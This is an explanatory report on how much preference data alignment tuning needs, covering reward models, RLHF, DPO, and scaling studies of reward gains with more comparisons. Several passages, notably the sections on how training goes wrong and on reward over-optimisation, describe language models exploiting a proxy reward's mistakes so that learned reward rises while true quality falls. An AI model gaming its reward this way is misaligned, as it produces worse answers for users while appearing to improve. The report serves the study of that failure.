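# How much preference data alignment tuning needs, and whether using it in stages reduces overfitting

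## What is preference data, and how is a model trained on it?

Preference data are records of which of two answers to the same prompt a person or another model judged better. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus (pre-training) and then to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Developers then tune it on preference data. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, attributes a modern model's safety and its fit to what people want mainly to this last phase. Good comparisons cost money, so it matters how much a model gains from more of them, how many times it can train on the same ones, and whether it generalises better when developers divide a fixed set into successive stages, as in the sDPO method.

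### A preference pair

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) asked four models for the consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements, and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the instruction. Falcon-40B-Instruct wrote two sentences that recommended taking them in the morning or afternoon and asking a healthcare professional. GPT-4 gave this answer a 3 because it lacked detail. LLaMA2-70B-Chat wrote a list (in the morning, after sun exposure, with a meal that contains fat, at the same time every day) with a warning about excessive intake, and got a 5.

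The prompt and those two answers form a preference pair, also called a comparison, with the longer answer marked as chosen and the shorter one as rejected. Of the other two answers, GPT-4's own got a 4 and the other got another 5. Four answers make six possible pairs, but the two answers rated 5 tie, so this rating yields five preference pairs.

"Chosen" means only that an answer is better than the alternative. Both answers in a pair can be wrong, as Nathan Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a dialogue dataset released by the AI company Anthropic, in which the prompt is "what is 7 plus 2" and the chosen answer is 11.

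### Who labels the pairs

At first, paid people judged which answers were better. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper, used workers from the labelling company Scale AI and described significant disagreement between labellers who understood the task in much the same way. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, according to the course slides *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025).

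Human preference data is expensive to collect, and the price of the labels is only part of the expense. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with weekly batches delivered over perhaps six weeks. The buyer should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches because the instructions are still being revised. It also needs to have its whole training pipeline ready before the first batch arrives. Lambert also says that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it.

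Most published experiments therefore rely on labels from a model, which are cheap. Cui and colleagues tested the quality of such labels by having three students compare 400 pairs of answers. Ties were allowed, so random guessing would agree a third of the time. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with one another between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. A GPT-4 label is thus roughly as reliable as one student's label, which is a modest standard. Model labels also contain systematic errors. Song lists studies in which model judges favoured longer answers, whichever answer came first, and answers from their own model family.

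Many experiments on preference tuning use UltraFeedback, the dataset behind the vitamin D example. Cui and colleagues took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, had four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 answer each prompt, and had GPT-4 score every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They counted 340,025 pairs, or about 5.3 per prompt. A common recipe, which Lambert describes, matches the highest-rated answer to each prompt with one random lower-rated answer. That leaves about 60,000 pairs, so two papers that both "train on UltraFeedback" may differ more than fivefold in the number of pairs. In either version, the answers come from 2023-era models and are not on-policy data (answers that the model in training wrote itself).

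### From comparisons to a score

A comparison is a verdict about two answers, and training needs a number for each. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

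Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen answer ("w" for winner), and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $r(x,y)$, and $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap.

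A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers typically take the fine-tuned language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and minimise

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters, $D$ for the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over it, and $\log$ for the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the network scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one.

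In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then trains to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta$ is the language model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ in response to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the fine-tuned model from which training starts. KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers that the trained model writes, measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's. The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalizes that movement. Rafailov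 and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, and that without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

### Training without a reward model

RLHF needs a second network and a reinforcement-learning loop in which the model keeps writing new answers. Rafailov and colleagues removed both with a piece of algebra, and named the result direct preference optimisation (DPO). The goal above has an exact solution:

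$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

The best model $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high-reward answers, more steeply when $\beta$ is small. $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it runs over every possible answer. But take logarithms and solve for the reward:

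$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between them. It cancels. Put the model in training in the place of $\pi^*$, and the loss for the whole dataset is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

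Each of the two inner logarithms is a log-ratio, the log of the chosen answer's probability divided by the rejected answer's under the same model. Their difference, multiplied by $\beta$, is the implicit reward margin. The loss has no separate KL term, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint enters only through the reference model.

Some numbers help. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −115, a log-ratio of −5. After some training the figures are −118 and −123, a log-ratio of +5. The log-ratio now stands 10 above the reference model's. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the margin is 1, the predicted preference for the chosen answer is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, and the loss on this pair is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. Other values at the same $\beta$:

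| Log-ratio minus the reference model's | Margin | Predicted preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.007 |

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers. If the log-probabilities had gone to −125 and −130, the margin would still be 1, even though the chosen answer would have become less likely than before training. The loss also never reaches zero. The gradient from each pair is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which shrinks as the margin grows but never vanishes, so another pass over pairs that the model already orders correctly keeps widening their margins. $\beta$ sets how much the log-ratio must change to reach a given loss. At $\beta = 0.5$, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, a gain of 10 in the log-ratio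 gives a margin of 5, where the gradient is almost zero. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same margin requires a gain of 50.

### What counts as an amount of data

Papers use "amount of data" for distinct prompts, for pairs, and for the number of times training uses those pairs. One experiment in the DPO paper shows how far apart these can lie. Rafailov and colleagues took 25,000 openings of film reviews, sampled four continuations of each and made all six pairs, which gives 150,000 pairs. The reward model that they trained for comparison went over them three times, for 450,000 uses. (One use of every example in the training set is a pass, or epoch.)

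These quantities do not substitute for one another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that comparisons from one labelling task are strongly correlated, and that when the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, a single pass made the reward model overfit. This is less surprising given that a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs and each answer appears in eight of them, so a single pass shows the model the same text eight times. Cui and colleagues had the same concern when they added older datasets to their reward-model training, so they capped the number of pairs at five per post.

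### How training goes wrong, and how to tell

Overfitting means fitting the training pairs in ways that do not carry over to unseen pairs or prompts. Over-optimisation means continuing to raise a learned reward after true quality has stopped rising or begun to fall. It can happen even when the reward model predicts unseen comparisons well, because a language model trained against it begins to write answers unlike any in the comparisons. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, only the implicit one. Rafailov and colleagues saw a slight late decline in one of their curves and left open whether it was over-optimisation.

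The simplest check for overfitting is held-out pair accuracy, which is how often the chosen answer gets the higher score on pairs set aside from training (for DPO, how often the margin is positive). If accuracy climbs on the training pairs but stalls or drops on the held-out pairs, the model is overfitting. Noisy labels keep the achievable accuracy well below 100%. A reward model that Cui and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback alone averaged 66.8% on four human-labelled datasets. This is a reasonable score given how often people disagree. Human raters in the DPO paper agreed with each other on 65% of comparisons between two good summarisers and on 87% when one of the two was plainly worse.

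Held-out loss applies the training loss formula to the pairs set aside, so it depends on how confident the model is as well as which answer it ranks higher. A pair in the wrong order has a loss of 1.31 at a margin of −1 and 5.01 at −5, but both count as one mistake when measuring accuracy. Loss can therefore rise while accuracy holds steady. Whether this matters depends on the answers the model then writes. In the supervised stage of InstructGPT, validation loss got worse after one epoch, but further epochs improved both the reward-model score and the human ratings.

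So experimenters also have the tuned model answer new prompts, and a judge, usually a strong language model, compares each answer with a baseline's. The share of comparisons the tuned model wins is its win rate. This measure comes closest to what users care about, but it depends on the judge and the judge's instructions. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO summaries with those of an RLHF model, DPO won 47% of the time when GPT-4 judged with a simple instruction, 54% when the instruction also asked for concision, and 58% when humans judged. In the sum above, GPT-4 preferred the wrong answer, 11, to a rambling answer that correctly reached nine.

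*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warns that it is risky to evaluate a model with the same people whose labels trained it, since the model may have learned their quirks. The same risk arises when GPT-4 both labels the pairs and judges the result. Cui and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments of their models against human judgments on 266 comparisons. The average win rates were close, at 67.3% from GPT-4 and 64.3% from humans, but only because large gaps on individual benchmarks partly cancelled out. On one benchmark GPT-4 gave their models 61.0% and the humans gave 46.3%, while on another GPT-4 gave 57.1% and the humans gave 68.1%.

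Pair-based measures cannot reveal over-optimisation, because held-out pairs contain old answers and over-optimisation appears in the tuned model's new ones. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Experimenters can detect over-optimisation by using a gold reward. They treat one strong reward model as the truth, label all the pairs with it, train on those labels, and then score the tuned model's new answers with the same gold model. If the learned reward rises while the gold reward falls, the model is over-optimised. Rafailov and colleagues did something similar for film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the truth and plotting its score against KL divergence. This method is less realistic than using human labellers, because they can disagree with one another, while a gold model's labels are consistent.

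## How much does a reward model gain from more comparisons?

A reward model usually improves a little each time its training data doubles. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1%, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8%. Going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 therefore added a little over 3%. With all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model came close to the accuracy of a single human, which left little room for improvement.

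Held-out accuracy cannot show over-optimisation, so Stiennon and colleagues also tuned language models against an earlier reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked people to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the penalty weakened, the ratings rose and then fell, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how this turning point depends on the amount of data. Their gold reward came from a 6-billion-parameter model, which labelled 100,000 pairs. They held out a tenth of these, trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the rest and optimised against the proxies. One way of doing so was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers and the experimenter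 keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold reward under best-of-N followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\, d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how steeply the reward rises at the start and $\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}$ how soon it bends back down. (This $\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}$ has nothing to do with the β of DPO.)

More comparisons gave a higher gold reward and less over-optimisation, but below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. Guessing gives a held-out loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.686, and training on 8,000 lowered it to 0.655. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684 and did not change the gold reward, so the improvement came from new comparisons, not extra training steps. The two coefficients changed smoothly with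 proxy size but less regularly with the number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues could not describe the effect of data with a clean formula.

Meta's report on its chat models, *Llama 2* (2023), showed that more human labels keep helping at a much larger scale. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches and retrained reward models of several sizes as they arrived. Accuracy was still rising when the collection ended. However, these results don't separate the effect of more data from the effect of newer data, because newer versions of the chat model wrote the answers in later batches. The reward models were also more useful when labellers had a clear preference. Meta's helpfulness model was right on 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs in which labellers had rated one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% of those they had marked negligibly better or unsure.

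### A limit on what comparisons can achieve

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposed the missing formula relating reward gain to the number of comparisons. Under this formula, the reward a language model can gain from M comparisons grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$ when its KL divergence from the starting model may not exceed K.

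Their theory starts from a simplified world. There is a large pool of possible answers, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the pool relevant. The developer has M comparisons between answers in the pool and had to choose the pairs without knowing the rewards. The starting model picks among the relevant answers without any knowledge of their rewards, so it earns $\mu$ on average. The tuned model may use the comparisons in any way at all, with or without a reward model. Its average gain $\Delta$ over the starting model then obeys

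$$\Delta \le s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof derives a limit from K and a limit from M separately, and the smaller one applies.

The limit from K comes from the price of being selective. Suppose that the tuned model picks only from the best 1/N of the answers. It has to make each of them N times as likely as before, which costs a KL divergence of $\log N$. In a bell curve, the best of N draws lies about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. A divergence of K therefore buys about $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations: two of them for a KL of 2, and four for a KL of 8. To make this exact, Aouad and colleagues use a standard inequality on how much an average can change when a distribution moves by a given KL divergence. For bell-curve rewards it gives, for every positive number $t$,

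$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t s^2}{2}$$

and the best choice, $t = \sqrt{2K}/s$, turns the right-hand side into $s\sqrt{2K}$. This is the square-root rise in KL that Gao and colleagues had seen at the start of their curves.

M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data carry no information about any other answer in the pool, so picking one of those gives an average reward of $\mu$. The tuned model can do no better than return the best answer that appears in the data and suits the prompt. On average, at most $2pM$ answers do both, and the expected best of that many draws from a bell curve is at most $s\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ above the mean. (The 1 allows for falling back on an average answer.) The limit would hold even if the data included the exact reward of every answer in them, so it is the same for noisy and noiseless labels.

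The paper also constructs a case that comes near the ceiling. Take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compare each with every other one, which uses all M comparisons. If the labels are noiseless, the result is a complete ranking. Given a prompt, the tuned model randomly draws about $e^K$ of the ranked answers that suit the prompt and returns the highest-ranked one, which keeps its KL divergence within K. The ranking covers only $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, while the ceiling allowed for 2M. This roughly halves the logarithm, so for large M and K the gain falls short of the ceiling by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$. With noisy labels, the construction ranks answers by the share of comparisons they won. The errors average out as M grows, and the same growth law holds.

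Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget K should grow in step with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget forgoes reward that the data could support, while with a larger one the data limit the gains and the language model risks moving further only to exploit the proxy's mistakes. Doubling the data justifies adding only $\log 2$, or about 0.7, to the budget. Since nobody can measure $p$ for a real dataset, the rule gives how fast the budget should grow but not its value. If testing showed that a KL of 6 worked best with 50,000 comparisons, the rule would give about 6.7 for 100,000 and 8.3 for 500,000.

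Earlier theoretical work examined how accurately comparisons determine the reward itself. Aouad and colleagues credit Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) with the first sample-complexity bounds for this kind of training, which are guarantees on how much data is enough. When the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, the standard way of fitting a Bradley–Terry model converges on the right weights. But a language model tuned on the fitted reward can still fail. It succeeds if it uses a pessimistic estimate, which scores answers lower when the data leave their reward uncertain, and if the comparisons cover the kind of answers a good model would write.

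These guarantees are compatible with a gain that grows as slowly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. In the construction above, the gain grows only at that rate even though noiseless labels rank the compared answers perfectly. Growth is slow because exceptional answers are rare, so each further step up the bell curve requires searching through many times more answers.

### The experimental test

To test the law on language models, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the gold model. They took 1,000 prompts from a public set of user conversations, sampled 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and split each prompt's answers into 300 pairs, using each answer once. The gold model labelled all 300,000 pairs. They then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for one pass over datasets ranging from 600 comparisons to the full 300,000.

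They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. They used the proxy for best-of-N, with many values of N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward it reached at any N. They also did this with exponential tilting, which keeps all 8,192 answers but gives more weight to those with a high proxy score, as an ideally tuned RLHF model would.

They fitted each set of peaks with $a + b f(M)$ and tried four functions for $f$. The share of the variation that each fit explains ($R^2$) was as follows in four of the ten settings:

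| Proxy | Labels | Optimisation | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | noiseless | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | noiseless | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Without label noise, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explains 97% to 99% of the variation for every proxy and both optimisation methods. Growth in proportion to M or to its square root clearly does not fit the data. The paper's abstract gives only the noiseless range; with noise, the figure is about 95% to 96%. In the noisy runs, the experimenters drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The trend held under this severe test, in which 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones.

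The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over plain $\log M$ is weaker. For the 0.6B proxy, no test separates the two functions, with or without label noise, and $\log M$ fits slightly better when the labels are noisy. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, the tests favour $\sqrt{\log M}$. The functions are hard to tell apart because they have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that range, $\sqrt{\log M}$ plotted against $\log M$ deviates from a straight line by at most about 4% of its total rise. The difference hardly matters for planning a dataset, because under either function each doubling of the data brings a similar, modest improvement.

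Consider a developer with 60,000 comparisons who thinks about buying another 60,000. The logarithm of M goes from 11.00 to 11.70 and its square root from 3.32 to 3.42, a rise of about 3%. This is not the percentage by which the reward gain rises, because the fitted curve has an intercept $a$. If a proxy with 600 comparisons gained nothing, for example, $a$ would be $-2.53b$ and the same purchase would raise the gain by 13%. A measure that doesn't depend on the intercept is the share of the whole improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons:

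| Doubling | Comparisons added | Rise in √log M | Share of the whole improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 to 1,200 | 600 | 0.13 | 13% |
| 60,000 to 120,000 | 60,000 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 150,000 to 300,000 | 150,000 | 0.10 | 10% |

Each doubling of the dataset improves the reward model nearly as much as the one before, but requires twice as many new comparisons. The last 150,000 comparisons improve it less than the 600 that took the dataset from 600 to 1,200.

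### How far the test supports the law

In this experiment, the number of prompts and the number of training steps both grew with the number of comparisons, M. Every prompt came with 300 pairs and each step used the pairs from two prompts, so training took one step at M = 600 and 500 steps at M = 300,000. The experiment therefore cannot show whether 300 new pairs on a prompt already in the data would have helped as much as 300 on a new prompt. This limits how well the worked example applies to other datasets. In this experiment, 60,000 comparisons cover 200 prompts, while in the common version of UltraFeedback about the same number covers about 60,000 prompts.

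The logarithm in the theory comes from assuming that comparisons carry information only about the answers in them. But the proxies were tested on answers to prompts that had not appeared in any comparison, so any gain there came from generalisation, which the theory represents only through the fraction $p$. The good fit therefore supports the curve more than it supports the explanation. The rewards also do not follow a bell curve exactly. For four prompts that the team examined, the distributions were skewed, most of all for a creative-writing prompt. The fits were still good, which suggests that the trend does not depend on the exact shape of the distribution.

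The expected gain also depends on $p$, the fraction of comparisons relevant to a given prompt. Best-of-N with N = 8,192 has a KL of about 8, while $\log M$ at 300,000 comparisons is 12.6. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt and the law held exactly, the KL limit would have flattened the curve after a few thousand comparisons. The curve kept rising, which suggests that about 1% of the comparisons or fewer mattered for any given prompt. This inference is loose because the theory fixes the gain only up to a constant factor. With $p$ at 1%, going from 60,000 to 120,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log(pM)}$ by 5%, compared with 3% if every comparison were relevant.

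The set-up was also easier than practice in three ways. The same model supplied all the labels and judged the outcome, so the labels reflected the same preferences as the final score. Aouad and colleagues found the best N for each proxy using the gold reward, which a developer cannot do. They also never trained a language model on the proxy's scores; both methods choose among answers that the original model had already written. They name human preferences and policy training as the next things to test.

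### Datasets of millions of comparisons

Two studies from 2025 used far more than 300,000 comparisons, and their curves only partly fit a slow logarithmic gain. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built about 15 million preference pairs from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange, pairing two answers to the same post and marking the one with more net votes as chosen. They trained Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters on the pairs in one pass and tracked the loss on 12 test sets.

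The effect of more data depended on the type of test. On test sets where one answer contained a planted error or missed the point of the question, the loss fell steadily with more data for models of every size. On the six sets where one answer was objectively right, as in mathematics or code, only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them. The 7-billion-parameter model got slightly better on two and worse on some of the harder ones, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not generalise to any. On sets that record which answer people or GPT-4 preferred, the loss soon stopped falling for all sizes and sometimes rose.

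Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains much of this last result. Very early in training, their model was right on 82% of the pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first kind then stayed level, while accuracy on the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. Training on the extra millions of pairs thus mainly made the model stop relying on length, which lowers its score on tests that reward length.

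In their best-of-N runs, the gain from more comparisons depended on the judge. They sampled 256 answers per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter chat model and used the 72-billion-parameter reward model, at various points in its training, to choose among them. On AlpacaEval, whose judge favours long answers, the results were best after 0.6 million pairs. On Arena-Hard, whose judge is instructed to value concision, the results kept improving up to 10 million pairs, even though the reward model and data were the same. Aouad and colleagues used a single gold model, so this conflict could not arise, and their law describes how the gain grows when the labels and the goal agree.

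A developer who wants to please particular users can treat such forum data as a preliminary stage and then train on purpose-made comparisons. For the 72-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues compared fine-tuning with and without the StackExchange stage on three datasets. The accuracies on a test of mathematical answers and a test of human preferences were:

| Fine-tuning data | Mathematics, without / with forum stage | Human preferences, without / with forum stage |
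|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 69.9 / 77.2 | 64.8 / 66.7 |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | 72.8 / 78.2 | 65.1 / 66.9 |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 79.4 / 83.0 | 68.1 / 68.9 |

Without the forum stage, using a dataset more than a hundred times as large raises accuracy on human preferences by 3.3 points. This is only a rough estimate of the effect of size, because the three datasets also differ in origin, but it is consistent with the small gain per doubling that Stiennon and colleagues measured. The forum stage helps most where purpose-made comparisons are scarcest. Millions of free comparisons can therefore replace some of the expensive ones, more so in mathematics than in matters of taste.

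The other large collection shows that more data may not improve a reward model unless the data is checked. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million after checking. They tested the effect of checking on an earlier version with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not produce a better reward model than the small, carefully selected set they started with. With checked pairs, the score rose throughout, and it rose most when the largest batch was added. About 290,000 pairs from the checked mixture, or 1.8% of it, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

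A law that depends only on M predicts a modest gain from 12 million extra pairs, whatever their source. The most likely reason it fails here is the kind of error in the labels. When Aouad and colleagues added noise, the wrong labels fell at random and mostly on pairs whose answers were about equally good, so the errors cancelled out as the data grew. In public datasets, many labels come from language models, which share biases such as the preference for longer answers, and adding more pairs with the same bias reinforces it. Liu and colleagues' experiments on their checking procedure are consistent with this explanation. Filtering the new pairs with a language model, without human guidance, raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, which may be chance, while having people check them raised it by 2.3 points.

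## How many preference pairs does direct preference optimisation need?

DPO has improved language models with as few as 1,000 preference pairs, and the developers of some open models have used more than 300,000. Few studies measure how results change between these amounts. DPO doesn't produce a separate reward model to test, so researchers usually tune a language model on each amount of data and then judge its answers. Each amount requires a full training run, so the resulting curves have few points and are noisy.

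### A curve up to 67,000 pairs

Bernardelle and Demartini (2024), in *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, pooled three public datasets totalling 84,060 preference pairs and used 80% of the pairs (67,248) for training. They drew random subsets of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the training pairs and tuned a fresh copy of OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, on each. They did this three times with different random seeds, which gave 15 models. They compared each tuned model with the untuned one on MT-Bench, a set of test questions on which a judge model picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. The gain from tuning, in percentage points, is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

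The gain mostly rose with the amount of data, but the average dipped at 60% (about 40,000 pairs) and then recovered. Two of the three runs had similar curves, while the third differed between 40% and 80%. Every subset was a random draw from the same pool, so there is no obvious reason why 40,000 pairs should be worse than 27,000. Bernardelle and Demartini could not explain the dip and thought more runs might smooth it out.

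They also repeated the experiment on each of the three sources separately, which took another 45 models:

| Training data | Training pairs | Peak gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara (conversations) | 6,048 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| OpenOrca (questions and answers) | 10,320 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| UltraFeedback (questions and answers) | 50,880 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| All three | 67,248 | 19.1 | 15.4 |

The smallest dataset reached nearly the same peak as one eight times its size. Bernardelle and Demartini attribute this to its conversational prompts, though the three datasets differ in other ways too. Each peak is also the highest of several noisy values, which overstates the gain when results are erratic, as with OpenOrca, whose average gain is less than half its peak.

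The advantage of the combined data is harder to dismiss. UltraFeedback makes up three quarters of the pool, so at each percentage the pooled subset is only about a third larger than the UltraFeedback one, yet its average gain is twice as high. The variety of the data seems to have mattered more here than the number of pairs.

It is less clear whether the curve levels off. Bernardelle and Demartini thought it did near the full dataset, partly because ties, which had become rarer as the data grew, became more common again at 100%. But MT-Bench has only 80 questions, each with one follow-up, so a run produces about 160 verdicts. If a third of those are ties and the rest split about evenly, the gain measured in one run has a standard error of 6 or 7 points. Averaging three runs would reduce this to about 4 points if all the verdicts were independent, but they aren't, because every run uses the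 same questions. One unusual run out of three can also change the average a lot.

The last step of the curve is also short, since going from 80% to 100% of the data is about a third of a doubling. If each doubling brings roughly the same gain, as under the √(log M) law for reward models, the last step accounts for only a seventh of the rise between 20% and 100%. A curve that rose 10 points over that range would rise 1.4 points in the last step, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this experiment.

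### The starting model and the goal

All 60 of these models started from one that could already follow instructions. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) compares models with and without that preparation. The researchers trained the pre-trained base version of Mistral-7B and the instruction-tuned version, using methods that add a small set of new weights and leave the original ones unchanged. The pairs came from BeaverTails, a dataset with labels for both quality and safety. For helpfulness, the chosen answer was the one labelled better, and for harmlessness, the chosen answer was safe and the rejected one unsafe.

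Training lasted 700 steps with 16 pairs per step, so no model was trained on more than 11,200 pairs. The researchers tested the models at several points during training, with five seeds, and plotted each score relative to the score after 1,600 pairs. With DPO, the instruction-tuned model kept improving at following instructions as the number of pairs grew, and the harmlessness pairs had an especially clear effect on it. The base model got considerably worse.

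The scores at the end of training show how far apart the two models ended up. In this test each model continues 1,000 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and a classifier scores the result, with higher scores for less toxic text:

| Starting model | Before DPO | Harmlessness pairs | Helpfulness pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 1.27 | 3.52 | 2.17 | −0.03 |
| Base | 1.26 | −3.70 | −9.38 | −9.42 |

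The harmlessness pairs made the base model more toxic, even though they made the other model safer. Performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 0.6 percentage points in any of these runs, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the damage. The researchers attribute the damage to DPO using the language model as its own reward model, because a base model is a poor one. They recommend supervised fine-tuning first and DPO second. The damage also depended on the training method. With a slightly different way of adding weights, the base model ended at 0.64 on the harmlessness pairs instead of −3.70.

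They suggest that harmlessness responds more clearly than helpfulness because it is a more objective preference, whereas helpfulness covers many different qualities. If so, a developer with a narrow goal may need fewer pairs than one who wants a generally better assistant. The experiment offers only limited support for exact numbers, because each point on the curve is a snapshot from one longer run, during which the learning rate was falling. A complete run on 1,600 pairs might give a different model from the snapshot taken after 1,600 pairs.

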